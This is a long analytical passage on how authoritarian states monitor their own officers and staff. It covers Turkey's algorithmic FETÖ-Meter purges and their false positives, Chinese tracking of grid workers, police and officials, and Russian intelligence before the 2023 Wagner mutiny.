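There is a serious argument for counting good marks against an officer. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) gives the official view, in which the Gülenist movement spent decades placing its members in the military and the police. It used people in the courts and the police to jail rival officers on false charges, then promoted its own members. According to investigators, it also gave members in the police the questions and answers for a promotion exam. In a service where this had happened, rapid promotion or glowing reports from a Gülenist commander would be some evidence of membership. The unit also looked for more specific signs, such as officers who had the same number of right answers in a military school exam.

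The official account also addresses the problem that investigators could not rely on accused officers to name their friends. Almost all of these officers denied taking part in the coup, and most denied belonging to the movement. Records at least allowed investigators to connect people who claimed not to know each other.

But these traces work best when they are combined and someone checks them. An exam mark identical to a colleague's means little on its own, but is suspicious if the two men also had the same patron. A spreadsheet that adds a few tenths of a point for each sign of talent will flag officers who rose through hard work as well as Gülenists who cheated.

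### How many officers, and how many mistakes?

Daily Sabah reports that the authorities had examined 810,000 people by September 2018 and identified 4,500 suspects in the navy. They had also found 600 "secret imams", civilians who allegedly handled the movement's members in the army. These figures can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because the 810,000 were serving and retired officers and their relatives. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish navy algorithm detects 4,500 allegedly Gülen-linked officers among 800,000 profiled* gives nearly the same numbers from a Turkish news site and says spouses and children were profiled too.

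In April 2021 the defence ministry said that it had dismissed 21,650 officers since the coup attempt and had proceedings under way against another 3,157. This total covers all branches and all grounds, and the number of dismissals based on the FETÖ-Meter is unknown. Turkut and Yıldız write that all 20,311 dismissals in an earlier total rested on it, which is hard to accept, since they also mention that the land forces had their own tool, called SORI. The press release for their study, Statewatch's *Turkey*, gives a figure of more than 13,000 dismissals based on the algorithm.

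Their evidence about mistakes comes from interviews with ten former naval officers, a small and skewed sample. The researchers found the officers through personal contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. All ten had lost their posts, were refugees or asylum seekers in Europe, and denied any connection with Gülen. They had good reason to describe the system at its worst, though several had documents. The interviews cannot establish how often the FETÖ-Meter was wrong, but they show some of the ways it could go wrong.

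One officer was among about 2,000 whom the navy suspected of using ByLock. The navy asked MİT to check, but filed a criminal complaint against them before getting an answer, and dismissed him. MİT later replied that it had found no trace of the app on his phone. Another officer's file showed him online in ByLock for four days without a break, which an expert told the court was technically and physically impossible. A third was told that he and his brothers had held accounts at Bank Asya in 2017, although the bank had closed a year earlier. These errors were in the data, so a more sophisticated model would have repeated them.

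Other cases involve the scoring criteria. One officer received a navy document that listed his master's degree from Purdue University, his mark of 97.5 out of 100 in English, his time as a military attaché and his work on sensitive projects. Two interviewees had heard that having a disabled child counted against an officer, on the theory that only a religious family would have continued the pregnancy. This is hearsay from briefings, and the published criteria that Turkut and Yıldız reproduce include nothing so explicit. But according to one officer who attended a six-hour briefing, Yaycı said there that any man who claimed to have met his wife on a bus must be hiding a marriage the movement had arranged.

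### Why most flags could be wrong

Even with clean data and sensible criteria, testing for a rare trait is difficult because the people without it far outnumber the people with it. Suppose that a military has 100,000 officers and that 1.5 percent of them are disloyal, which makes 1,500 disloyal officers and 98,500 loyal ones. The 1.5 percent is the base rate, or the share of a group that has the trait a test looks for. The real rate of disloyalty is unknown, so this example uses the official share of personnel who took part in the coup attempt.

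Suppose a test catches 90 percent of the disloyal officers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the loyal ones. It would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 disloyal officers and 4,925 loyal ones, so only about one in five of the 6,275 flagged officers would be disloyal. The false positives outnumber the correct flags because there are far more loyal officers than disloyal ones.

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

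| Share of officers who are disloyal | Disloyal officers flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,350 | 4,925 | 22% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The Turkish government could reasonably object to the first row because the 8,651 do not include members of a secret network who stayed at home on 15 July, so the share of Gülenists among officers may have been much higher. But that figure does include 1,676 private soldiers and 1,224 cadets, some of whom may only have followed orders.

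A better test would help, but it would have to be very accurate. With a base rate of 1.5 percent, at least half of the flags would be right only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 1.4 percent of loyal officers. For at least nine in ten flags to be right, the limit is about 0.15 percent. Turkut and Yıldız give no error rate for the FETÖ-Meter, but researchers have at least tried to measure the accuracy of American software that flags police officers.

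The usual remedy is to give the 6,275 flagged officers a second test. If it is just as accurate as the first, 1,215 disloyal officers and about 246 loyal ones will still be flagged, so 83 percent of the remaining flags will be right. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and many of the FETÖ-Meter's criteria don't. A family that sent a child to a Gülenist school might have paid the fees from a Bank Asya account, and might have a cousin who taught there. An officer from that family collects points under three criteria for one fact about his life. A good informant is much closer to an independent test, because he knows the officer personally and doesn't rely on the file.

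A test for links to Gülen shows whom an officer knows, but what mattered on 15 July was what Major O.K. would do when a fellow member asked him to help kidnap someone. According to Cumhuriyet's *15 July’s enigmatic figure escapes prosecution*, he admitted that his "big brother" in the movement had once taken him to Pennsylvania to meet Gülen, so the test would have correctly flagged him. If the army had dismissed him in June, he could not have gone to MİT in July. It did dismiss him after the coup, but later reinstated him, and he ended up on MİT's staff.

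A ruler who is frightened enough may think it worthwhile to dismiss four loyal officers to get rid of one plotter, at least until he needs them for a war. But this weakens the threat of punishment, because an officer cannot lower his score by behaving loyally. He cannot change the school he went to or the bank his sister used. Once he realises that, he is in much the same position as the 600 officers on the ByLock list.

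### The payphone investigations

Prosecutors have used even thinner evidence against soldiers in the form of payphone records. They believe that the movement's civilian handlers avoided mobile phones and called their contacts one after another from payphones, often in kiosks and grocery shops. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey detains 31 linked to the military in raids targeting Gülen movement*, when an alleged member's number appears in a payphone's records, investigators assume that the numbers called just before and just after it also belong to people with Gülen links. Investigators have only the calls' metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where), not their content.

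Suppose a handler calls five officers in a row from a kiosk. If investigators already know the third, the numbers called just before and after his belong to two more officers. If they know only the first, the number after his belongs to an officer, but the one before it belongs to whoever the previous customer called. And if the known officer's number is there because his mother called him, both neighbouring numbers probably belong to strangers. The inference is much stronger if the same two numbers appear side by side at different payphones on different days, because that is unlikely to happen by chance.

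A single call can't be checked in this way. Turkish Minute's *Sergeant detained for making call from pay phone* relays a report about a sergeant, A.T., who lost his mobile phone and called his own number from a payphone to find it. Nobody answered, so he called his roommate, also in the military, and they spoke for 13 seconds. In the payphone's records, this would look like a handler calling two soldiers in succession. Alleged Gülenists already arrested by the police had used the same payphone. The police detained the sergeant six years after the call. The court released him pending trial but jailed his roommate, without giving grounds.

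These investigations have continued for years. In May 2025 an Istanbul court ordered the arrest of 61 officers accused of payphone contacts. They were among 65 military and police officers detained a few days earlier across 36 provinces (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey arrests 61 active-duty military officers over Gülen links*). Daily Sabah's *15 detained in FETÖ probe targeting land forces network* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors in Ankara issued 22 warrants in a payphone case against an alleged network in the land forces, and police detained 15 people. Ten of the 22 suspects were still serving. The earlier purges may have missed them for almost a decade, the method may keep producing new suspects from old call records, or both.

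### ByLock in court

ByLock data was stronger evidence in some cases. Yetkin tells of a minister who asked security officials about a childhood friend in custody. The friend had no Bank Asya account, no subscription to a Gülenist newspaper and no children in Gülenist schools. But MİT had a document showing that he had used ByLock to contact the head of the movement's military network in his province 109 times in a year. The minister decided not to intervene. Such a pattern of contact is far more informative than the presence of the app, yet the FETÖ-Meter gives 4 points for using ByLock or merely downloading it.

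Turkish courts similarly treated involvement in the ByLock network as enough to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, on the grounds that only Gülenists used the app. Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey*, a submission to the United Nations, disputes that claim. ByLock was available in app stores, with more than 100,000 downloads from Google's alone, and forensic experts, including the Dutch firm Fox-IT, have rejected the claim that it served only the movement. By 2020 the authorities had reportedly identified and prosecuted more than 92,000 people for using it.

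On 26 September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Yüksel Yalçınkaya's rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association, as well as the principle that nobody may be punished without a law. A Turkish court had convicted him mainly because of ByLock. The Turkish courts had presumed ByLock users guilty almost automatically, which made it nearly impossible for them to prove their innocence. The courts had not considered what Yalçınkaya's messages said or what he intended by them. The Grand Chamber called the problem systemic, with about 8,500 similar applications waiting, and told Turkey to take general measures.

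The judgment concerns law, but it also bears on the problem of false positives. A court can weed them out if it hears the defendant's explanation and looks at the messages, but not if it treats the flag as proof. In September 2024 the court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again, declaring that its first verdict had been lawful.

### The people around the spreadsheet

Yaycı called the FETÖ-Meter a "decision support program", and on paper his superiors still made the decisions. His staff also did much of the judging, since they obtained the data, picked values within the ranges and passed on the results. Yaycı chose these staff himself, either from people close to him or from officers who had earlier stood trial in the disputed Ergenekon and Balyoz cases, two sets of mass trials of alleged coup plotters.

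This was a clever way for a ruler worried about Gülenists to find guards he could trust. The government says that Gülenists in the police and judiciary fabricated those trials, so these officers had spent time in jail because of the people they were now looking for. They were very unlikely to protect a Gülenist, but they also had a motive for revenge and could not be expected to give a suspect the benefit of the doubt.

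They may already have known whom they wanted to find. Yaycı said he had started work on the system seven or eight years before the coup. An interviewee who spent three months in the unit told Turkut and Yıldız that he had transferred names from existing lists of thousands of officers. He said the lists gave ranks from before 2016 and included officers who had died. If he is right, the scores partly served to justify choices made years earlier. Turkut and Yıldız also cite as support that almost half of their interviewees were abroad on the night of the coup. This is weaker evidence, because the criteria count a foreign posting against an officer anyway.

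The unit also used its findings to recruit informants. An officer who attended a briefing in Gölcük said that Yaycı spent almost half of it urging the audience to confess and tell him what they knew, in return for "a safe way out". Daily Sabah confirms that some of the officers the system had identified agreed to cooperate and helped to uncover others. Turkish law encourages this through its provisions on "effective remorse", which allow a member of a criminal organisation who gives useful information after his arrest to have his sentence cut by between a third and three quarters. This gives suspects a strong incentive to talk, but also to invent things. One interviewee said that senior officers had beaten suspects and given them electric shocks at the General Staff to make them name others, which would make their information even less reliable.

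Prosecutors still depend on informants. *Turkey / The situation of members/followers of the Gülen movement* (2026), a survey by Maatietopalvelu, the Finnish Immigration Service's country information unit, lists ByLock and payphone calls among the evidence used in cases from 2025 and 2026. In some cases the authorities also used anonymous witnesses, and some suspects won their release by showing effective remorse. In a recent case against an alleged network in the police, Daily Sabah reports, prosecutors started from a memory card obtained from a secret witness code-named "Garson" (waiter). The card held the movement's own ratings of its members' loyalty, which prosecutors supported with call records, location data from phone masts and testimony from other witnesses. Without the card from this witness, they would have had little digital data to analyse.

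Yaycı himself lost his position in 2020, when he was the navy's chief of staff and well known as the architect of a maritime agreement with Libya. On 15 May Erdoğan moved him by presidential decree to a post at the General Staff. Al-Monitor (2020) called him the first high-ranking officer to be demoted by decree rather than at the Supreme Military Council. Yaycı said he heard the news at 3 a.m. and that even the commander of the navy had not known. He resigned on 18 May, complaining of "lies and slander via a plot" and comparing his treatment with the methods of the Gülenists (Duvar English's *Rear admiral who resigned after Erdoğan's demotion says he was set up*).

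Nobody has established why Yaycı lost his post. Şener, who had published the scoring card, blamed Gülenists in the army and said they had falsely accused Yaycı of rigging tenders. A columnist cited in Turkish Minute's *Turkish admiral behind Libya accord, post-coup purge in navy resigns after reassignment* pointed to an influential business group with an interest in contracts. Protothema's *Erdogan removes Navy chief of staff from active duty* (2020) relays a Turkish report that he had fallen out with the defence minister, Hulusi Akar. This last explanation best fits Akar's behaviour, since he soon afterwards praised the armed forces for saying "we" instead of "I", which Duvar English's *Turkish army on duty with selfless personnel, defense minister says* took as a reference to Yaycı.

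Whatever the reason, Erdoğan removed Yaycı, who had built files on 810,000 people, by decree. Yaycı left with an angry letter, whereas Kzar in Iraq had attempted a coup. Yaycı's files gave him power over other officers' careers, but others could still remove him, and he was no better protected against an accusation than the officers he had scored.

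## China: tracking grid workers, police and officials

The Turkish navy scored its officers on records of their past. Chinese local governments also track their staff during the working day, using phones and cameras that show where they are and what they have done there. Most of those tracked are unarmed neighbourhood staff called grid workers, but some authorities also track police officers and civil servants. China is where digital surveillance would be most likely to have made informants unnecessary.

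### What grid workers do

A grid is a small part of a town or rural area, and a grid worker is the person whom the local authorities pay to know everyone in it. Beijing introduced the system in 2004, and the Communist Party leadership extended it across the country from 2013. By 2020 the province of Jiangsu reportedly had 120,000 grids, with about 670 residents each, and nearly 300,000 grid workers, according to Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* gives a planned national total of up to 1.4 million. (If every province had as many per head as Jiangsu, there would be over five million, so Jiangsu may be counting part-timers.)

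Grid workers mostly collect information. In Jianyang, a city in Sichuan, their official list has 135 tasks, from spotting fire hazards to settling disputes and spreading propaganda. In Shenzhen, they go door to door with a work phone, recording who lives in each flat, where they work and what contract they have with the landlord. *Weaving the Net* (2023), a study of these workers, notes that cameras and sensors alone cannot easily supply such data. In February 2020, staff from a court in Beiliu, in southern China, used the data while informing residents about Covid-19. With help from grid workers and their population records, they filled in missing addresses and phone numbers and delivered 31 summonses that the court had previously been unable to deliver.

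Grid workers are weak enforcers. They have no investigative powers and only assist in police matters, but during the pandemic they sealed the doors of people in home quarantine and moved others to quarantine centres, sometimes by force. They are not informants, because they work openly, and in Shenzhen they wear a uniform that one of them described as 90 percent like a police uniform.

Shenzhen's grid workers have little reason to work hard and might well skip some of the work. They are on contracts of one to three years with outsourcing companies and earn 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about half the city's average salary. They can join the civil service only by passing its entrance exam. One worker who had done the job for eight years wrote online that it felt like "just getting a job for food and waiting to die", though people who post about their jobs on forums may be unhappier than the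 rest.

### How supervisors check the work

Local governments use several tools to check that grid workers do their jobs. A grid worker's phone reports its GPS position in real time, so a supervisor can see whether he went to his grid or stayed at home. He could still lend the phone to a colleague, so he also has to upload live photos to prove he is on patrol. Body cameras can record what he says and does at a resident's door.

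The results of this tracking affect workers' pay. Drawing on interviews, Guo (2024) describes in *Under Watchful Eyes* a system in which neighbourhood surveillance staff can lose up to 10 points a month. They lose one point each for failing to visit a person on the watch list and failing to keep patrol records, and two to five points for failing to stop a complaint from turning into collective action. One worker in Shenzhen reported that a supervisor checks registrations every month and fines workers 300 yuan, or 5 to 7.5 percent of their monthly pay, if they have missed three or more residents.

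The condition p × q × L > g is easy to meet here. A worker who skips a patrol gains only an hour's rest, so g is small and a modest fine is enough. GPS raises p, the chance that somebody notices. Follow-through, q, can also be high because the penalty requires no arrest. A supervisor enters the deduction and the payroll office pays the worker less. The worker has no weapon or troops, and his employer can replace him when his contract ends.

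Even so, the supervisor has to be willing to enter the deduction. If his own superiors judge him by how well his grids are doing, he has a reason to overlook failures, even if the workers are tracked better.

The tools are also much better at showing that a worker was present than that he did the job properly. In Touzha, a town in north-western China, 25 of the 100 points in a grid worker's assessment are for recording residents' opinions and keeping a journal of their mood. A supervisor can count the entries but cannot tell from the phone whether the worker made them up. In Ziyan, a township in Shanxi, 80 of the 100 points are for information and statistics, which gives workers more reason to fill in every box than to make sure the contents are true. Mittelstaedt finds that the centres that receive the data often get faulty or incomplete records. He attributes this to a lack of clear directives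 from the central government, and also thinks the impossible workload pushes grid workers towards whatever is easiest.

### Do cities have fewer protests when they track grid workers?

The sociologist Han Zhang makes the strongest case that this monitoring works. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary of his research from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes his theory of a "two-layer panopticon", named after a prison designed so that a guard can see every inmate. The state watches citizens in the first layer and its own frontline workers in the second. Zhang thinks the second layer is necessary because information alone does not prevent a protest. A worker has to visit the angry residents, and may be unmotivated, afraid of the risk or unable to keep up with the work.

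Zhang and his team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to track digital surveillance of citizens and of frontline staff. Cities that digitally monitored their grid workers had a statistically significant decrease in protests. Zhang argues that either kind of surveillance can reduce protests on its own and that the two may also reinforce each other. He expects monitoring staff to appeal to dictators because it costs less than mass surveillance and the public accepts it more readily.

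"Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the decrease. It does not mean that the decrease was large or that monitoring caused it. The timing of the purchase alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a city that usually has 10 protests a year has a bad year with 18. Alarmed local leaders buy a tracking system, and the next year the city is back to 10. Protests have fallen by 44 percent since the purchase, but they would have fallen anyway. A comparison with cities that had an equally bad year and bought nothing would help separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of timing.

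Cities also choose what to buy, and leaders worried enough about protests to track their grid workers have probably taken other steps at the same time, such as hiring more of them or paying off people with grievances. Zhang's data covers purchases of mass surveillance, which partly addresses this problem, but contracts for GPS devices would not show cash payments to laid-off workers.

A contract also shows only that a city bought trackers, not whether anyone used them. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose book *The Sentinel State* (2024) estimates how many informants China has, sees this problem in research on Chinese surveillance generally. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says that nearly all coverage of the technology is about buying hardware, and that very little is known about how the systems work. Zhang's estimate may be too low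 if some of the trackers went unused, or too high if the cities that buy them are simply better run.

Independent evidence supports the mechanism, though. In a statistical analysis, Guo finds that a complaint is significantly less likely to grow into unrest where there are more human surveillance agents, while more cameras have no such effect. She attributes this to local knowledge. An agent can reassure one resident that the authorities will address his complaint, and warn another about what will happen if he doesn't stop. If hiring more agents has this effect, getting more work out of the existing ones should have some of it too.

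*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, fits this fairly well. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. The density of cameras had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Cameras did suppress protests in the most heavily watched places, but only within about 200 metres, and some of the protests may have moved a few streets away. Cities with facial recognition, by contrast, had fewer protests overall, especially if they also had many cameras. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows. (Guo finds that digital surveillance does reduce the number of protests. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a count of cameras leaves out the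 software behind them.)

An algorithm can identify a protest organiser, but someone still has to go to his flat, so supervising the people who make these visits plausibly matters. A fall in protests is not enough evidence for Zhang's claim that the Chinese government has solved the problem of shirking.

### Hard-working but disloyal

A grid worker who sympathises with tenants planning a protest against a demolition could walk his whole route, upload his photos and register every resident, but not report the tenants' meeting. His GPS trace would not reveal the omission. If the protest went ahead, he would lose some points, but so would a colleague who had known nothing about it. To find out that he knew, his supervisor would need either a message that mentions him or information from somebody who was at the meeting.

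The way local governments recruit makes this problem more likely. Of 88 job notices that Mittelstaedt collected, 45 set household registration requirements, which suggests a preference for locals. Residents talk more easily to local workers, but these workers are also more open to pressure from their neighbours. Greitens described much the same trade-off for whole security agencies, which learn more about society if they recruit from all parts of it.

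Recruiters use older methods to judge loyalty. Fifty-seven of the notices include political requirements. In Shiyan, a city in Hubei, candidates who pass the exam and interview are assessed on their politics, ideology and moral qualities. GPS tracking is then used to check how hard recruits work.

### Police officers on a live map

Police officers are a harder test, because they are armed and the ruler may need them to use force. A cloud system in Guizhou, a province in south-western China, tracks every police officer's movements and reports their status live, according to Chen's 2019 newspaper report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*.

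The obvious use of such a system is to catch shirking, since a commander can see when an officer has been parked in one place for hours. It could also catch some disloyalty. If thirty officers drove to the provincial television station at 2 a.m. without orders, the map would show them gathering. If they switched off their devices first, as Major Aldemir told O.K. to do in Turkey, all thirty would disappear from the map at once, which would also be a warning. But the person watching the map also works for the police and may be part of the plot.

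Tracking officers' locations doesn't reveal whether they will refuse an order, because they can refuse without going anywhere. The policemen at the railway station in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 were where their commanders wanted them. A live map would have shown that they were all present, but not whether they would have charged. It would also have shown that half the militiamen were missing, but their commanders could already see that.

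The Diplomat (2023) describes an officer near a tourist site in Beijing who had to check the identity cards of random passers-by every hour to fill a strict quota set by his superiors. He considered this busywork and said he wanted to help people, not intimidate them. He had three assistants but did not trust them even to check identity cards. A digital system would presumably have scored him well, because he was where he should have been and met his quota. He voiced his doubts about the job in conversation, where an informant could have heard them.

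The quota can also interfere with the work it measures. The officer said the checks took time away from a busy schedule. Tracking makes such a quota easier to enforce, whether or not the quota is useful. American police unions have resisted comparable monitoring, but Chinese officers have no independent union to resist it.

### Officials and Zero Trust

Some Chinese authorities have also used GPS to track civil servants. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Starts Tracking Underperforming Officials With GPS* (2017) reports that Yulin, a city of more than three million people in Shaanxi, ordered village officials to carry trackers while in their assigned villages. The order came less than two weeks after government inspectors issued a damning report on poverty relief in one of Yulin's counties and four local officials lost their posts. In 2011, a county in Chongqing required officials to carry phones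 with GPS at all times to try to stop suspected illicit activity.

Inspectors in Yulin had found absenteeism and poor record-keeping before officials there began wearing trackers. One village had also declared itself free of poverty although incomes were below the required minimum. An official who wore a tracker and stayed in that village all year could still have sent in the same false declaration.

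Zero Trust, an AI system for catching corrupt officials, was much more ambitious. It combined data from different sources to evaluate the work and personal lives of millions of government employees. For example, an official might approve a road contract for a company owned by his wife's brother, and a month later his wife might buy a flat that costs twenty years of his salary. The land registry has a record of the flat, another office has a record of who owns the company, and a third has the contract. None of these offices has a reason to be suspicious, but a program that links the three records can find the pattern quickly.

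This is better evidence than most of what the FETÖ-Meter used. A flat that an official could not afford is much more closely connected with bribery than good exam marks are with treason. It still isn't proof, because the official's wife may have inherited money, so somebody has to ask how the flat was paid for.

Chen reports that Zero Trust had helped to catch 8,721 officials, an average of about 290 in each of the only 30 counties and cities where it operated. These places made up about 1 percent of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions. Chen also describes resistance from officials and raises the possibility that places were turning the system off because it was too efficient.

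This account relies largely on one newspaper report, and the number of people caught is weak evidence of accuracy without the number wrongly accused. Officials might switch such a system off because of false alarms, cost or concern for the privacy of people's bank and property records. But a county leader who expects it to find 290 of his colleagues, and perhaps himself, already has a strong motive to do so. If the people under surveillance can switch the system off, they can bring p back down to zero.

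The central government could run the system itself, but it would still depend on records that local officials enter. Chen mentions that companies such as ZTE have won government contracts for blockchain technology, which makes it hard to alter a record once it is stored. This is intended to stop unauthorised people from changing government data, but it does not prevent an authorised person from entering a false record.

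Corruption is also different from disloyalty. A corrupt official may be very loyal, since he could lose his money and his freedom if the regime fell, while an honest one may despise the regime. A ruler might even prefer to leave a useful official in office and keep the file on his bribes until he doubts the official's loyalty. In that case the data gives the ruler grounds to punish the official, but he has learned of the disloyalty some other way.

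### The army

Pei says only regime insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule today. The most dangerous insiders are the generals, and there is very little public evidence about how the army monitors them digitally. Pei says the technical details of even the civilian system are highly classified.

China's purges of senior commanders are public, and one case suggests how the authorities investigate such officers. In July 2023 the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement since October 2017. Li Shangfu had headed the department for most of that time and was by then defence minister. He disappeared from public view about a month later, and the party expelled him in June 2024 for taking bribes. The authorities evidently wanted people to denounce their colleagues. But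 the department probably already had suspicions, since it asked about a particular period, and these could have come from an inspector, an informant or a bank record.

The later announcements contain even less about methods. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run the armed forces' department for political work and personnel. In January 2026 the ministry said that Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. The official statements mention violations of discipline and law, and in the case of the nine officers very large sums of money, but not how the investigations began, so it is unclear whether the first evidence came from data, a denunciation or inspectors.

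Xi removed Miao, whose department had assessed the political reliability of other officers, including generals. If a system had scored their loyalty, its results would probably have gone to Miao or his staff. After January 2026 the commission's only remaining member besides Xi was Zhang Shengmin, the head of the discipline inspectors who investigated the generals. Xi would have to rely on someone else to investigate Zhang.

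The civilian system both monitors former soldiers and recruits them as grid workers. Pei lists them among the "Key Individuals" whose whereabouts local officials and informants must verify in person. Many of the notices Mittelstaedt studied relax the educational requirements for grid workers when applicants are retired soldiers or party members.

### Informants in the age of cameras

Pei estimates from local government yearbooks that general informants, called *xinxiyuan*, make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Chinascope reports a slightly higher range from his work, 10.2 to 15.8 million for the 2010s. Neither range includes the informants the police recruit themselves. Chinascope reports 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" as of 2022. It also reports that 830,000 to 1.2 million "eyes and ears" work for ordinary beat officers in any given year.

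| | East Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main domestic secret police | 91,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of the population | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
| Informants of all kinds (East Germany) or general informants (China) | 189,000 | 9.8–15.4 million |
| Citizens per informant | 89 | 91–143 |

The figures for the secret police come from The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), which calculates that China would need 8.4 million secret policemen to match the Stasi's ratio of secret police to population. On this measure, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues were right that a modern dictatorship can manage with far fewer staff. But Pei does not think technology is the main reason. The party spreads surveillance tasks among universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, and has committees at every level of the state to coordinate them. He considers the Chinese system better organised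 and more economical than its Soviet-bloc predecessors, even without the technology.

China may have less than a tenth as many Stasi-style informants per head as East Germany did. Counting all informants, it has nearly as many per head, despite its cameras, but its general informants (*xinxiyuan*) do a different job. China Books Review (2024) quotes Pei as saying that only about 3 percent of the information they provide concerns people such as dissidents or members of banned religious groups, while the rest is about what is going on in society. The informants recruited by the police are closer to the Stasi's. There are between 1.4 and 1.8 million of them, or one for every 800 to 1,000 citizens, and some of them work on ordinary crime.

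Technology may have replaced the missing nine-tenths, since officers who can read a man's messages may no longer need his neighbour to inform on him. But nobody has published figures over time showing that the number of informants fell as cameras spread, and Pei's numbers are rough. Local officials may also exaggerate their informant numbers in yearbooks, or count people who never report anything.

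Pei thinks the system depends mainly on labour and organisation, and that technology has added to them. A person can avoid much digital surveillance by wearing a mask or leaving his phone at home. On sensitive dates, such as the annual session of parliament, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. They could not do this for everyone on the two main blacklists, which Pei estimates contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Teams of five for even the lower number would require 36.5 million people, about eighteen times the number of uniformed police.

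The police also still recruit informants. According to China Leadership Monitor, an authoritative policing textbook lists this among the main tasks of the units that protect political security, which deal with threats to the party from society at large. Pei's estimates do not show how many informants there are inside the police or the army, so the continued use of civilian informants is only indirect evidence of how enforcers are watched. But soldiers, like dissidents, can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones behind.

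The pandemic was a good test of whether machines could replace human agents, because the authorities had health and travel codes on people's phones and very strong public reasons to use them. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, studied four urban and rural communities in this period and found that human agents remained indispensable. Digital management even created work for people in Shenzhen, which recruited 16,000 grid workers, one of the largest such workforces in China, to fill its database of buildings and residents. For a pilot scheme in the city, the company EiDlink developed an electronic identity app that uses facial recognition and the city's registration database. The company's marketing video shows a grid worker at the door, holding the phone.

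## Russia: the Wagner mutiny and drones over the front

China's trackers mostly follow unarmed people, but in June 2023 the Russian government faced Wagner, a heavily armed force whose leader had turned against the army's command. The government seems to have had at least two days' warning, yet Wagner seized the headquarters of a military district and drove to within about 200 km of Moscow.

### The mutiny

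Wagner was a mercenary company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer who had built his business on Kremlin connections. Lassila and Zavadskaya (2023), in *Russia after the Wagner mutiny*, call such companies extensions of the Russian army with more freedom on the ground. They add that unofficial actors like Prigozhin can help a president keep official elites in check, which makes Wagner a loose form of counterbalancing. Putin also kept his official forces divided. He never reunited the Soviet KGB, which his predecessor had split up, so the FSB handled internal security while other agencies handled foreign intelligence and his own protection. In 2016 he added a National Guard under Viktor Zolotov, the former head of his bodyguard.

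On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, according to *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023). Prigozhin, who stood to lose control of Wagner, refused the next day. Two days later Putin publicly backed the ministry. On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin announced that his commanders would punish those responsible for Russian deaths and destroy anyone who resisted. By morning his fighters had surrounded the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, a command centre for the war in Ukraine, and a column was driving north. At 7.25 p.m. on 24 June he said it was turning back. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had brokered a deal under which Prigozhin would move to Belarus and the authorities would drop the charges against him.

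### What the Russian state knew

Most of the evidence comes from Western officials who spoke anonymously to newspapers, and from Russian officials who wanted to look well informed. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint reprinted, cites Western officials who said the FSB learned of the plot two days before Prigozhin was due to carry it out. He planned to capture the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, while they visited a region bordering Ukraine. A month later the Washington Post cited Ukrainian and European security officials who said the Russian security services had warned Putin at least two or three days before the mutiny, an account summarised in The Moscow Times' *Putin Appeared Paralyzed in First Hours of Wagner Mutiny* (2023).

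The two reports count from different days. The Journal counts back from the planned date and says that Prigozhin then moved early. If he had planned to strike on 25 June, for example, the FSB would have learned of it on the 23rd, the day he began. The Post counts back from the mutiny itself, which puts the warning at around 21 June. In The Insider's *Russia’s Spies Say Putin Faces More Coups*, an FSB officer said that an elite unit, Alpha, moved to guard the agency's Moscow headquarters two days before the mutiny. That fits the Post's date, although the officer did not know whether there was a connection and said he and his colleagues had known nothing.

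| Who | When they knew | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Signs some days earlier, briefing on 21 June | Western agencies used intercepts and satellite images |
| FSB | Two days before the planned date | Unknown |
| Putin | At least two or three days before the mutiny | Warning from his security services |
| National Guard | Unclear | Leaks from "Prigozhin's camp" |
| FSB officers and informants in Wagner | Unknown whether they knew | Unknown |

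The best evidence for a human source is Zolotov's statement on 27 June. TASS's *National Guard chief believes West knew in advance* reports him saying that there were "rather specific" leaks from Prigozhin's camp about a mutiny between 22 and 25 June. But he spoke after the event, when he had good reason to show that he had not been surprised, and he used the leaks to argue that the West had inspired the mutiny. The leaks also need not have come from an informant. Somebody in the camp may have warned a friend in the National Guard, or spoken carelessly on a phone that the FSB was tapping.

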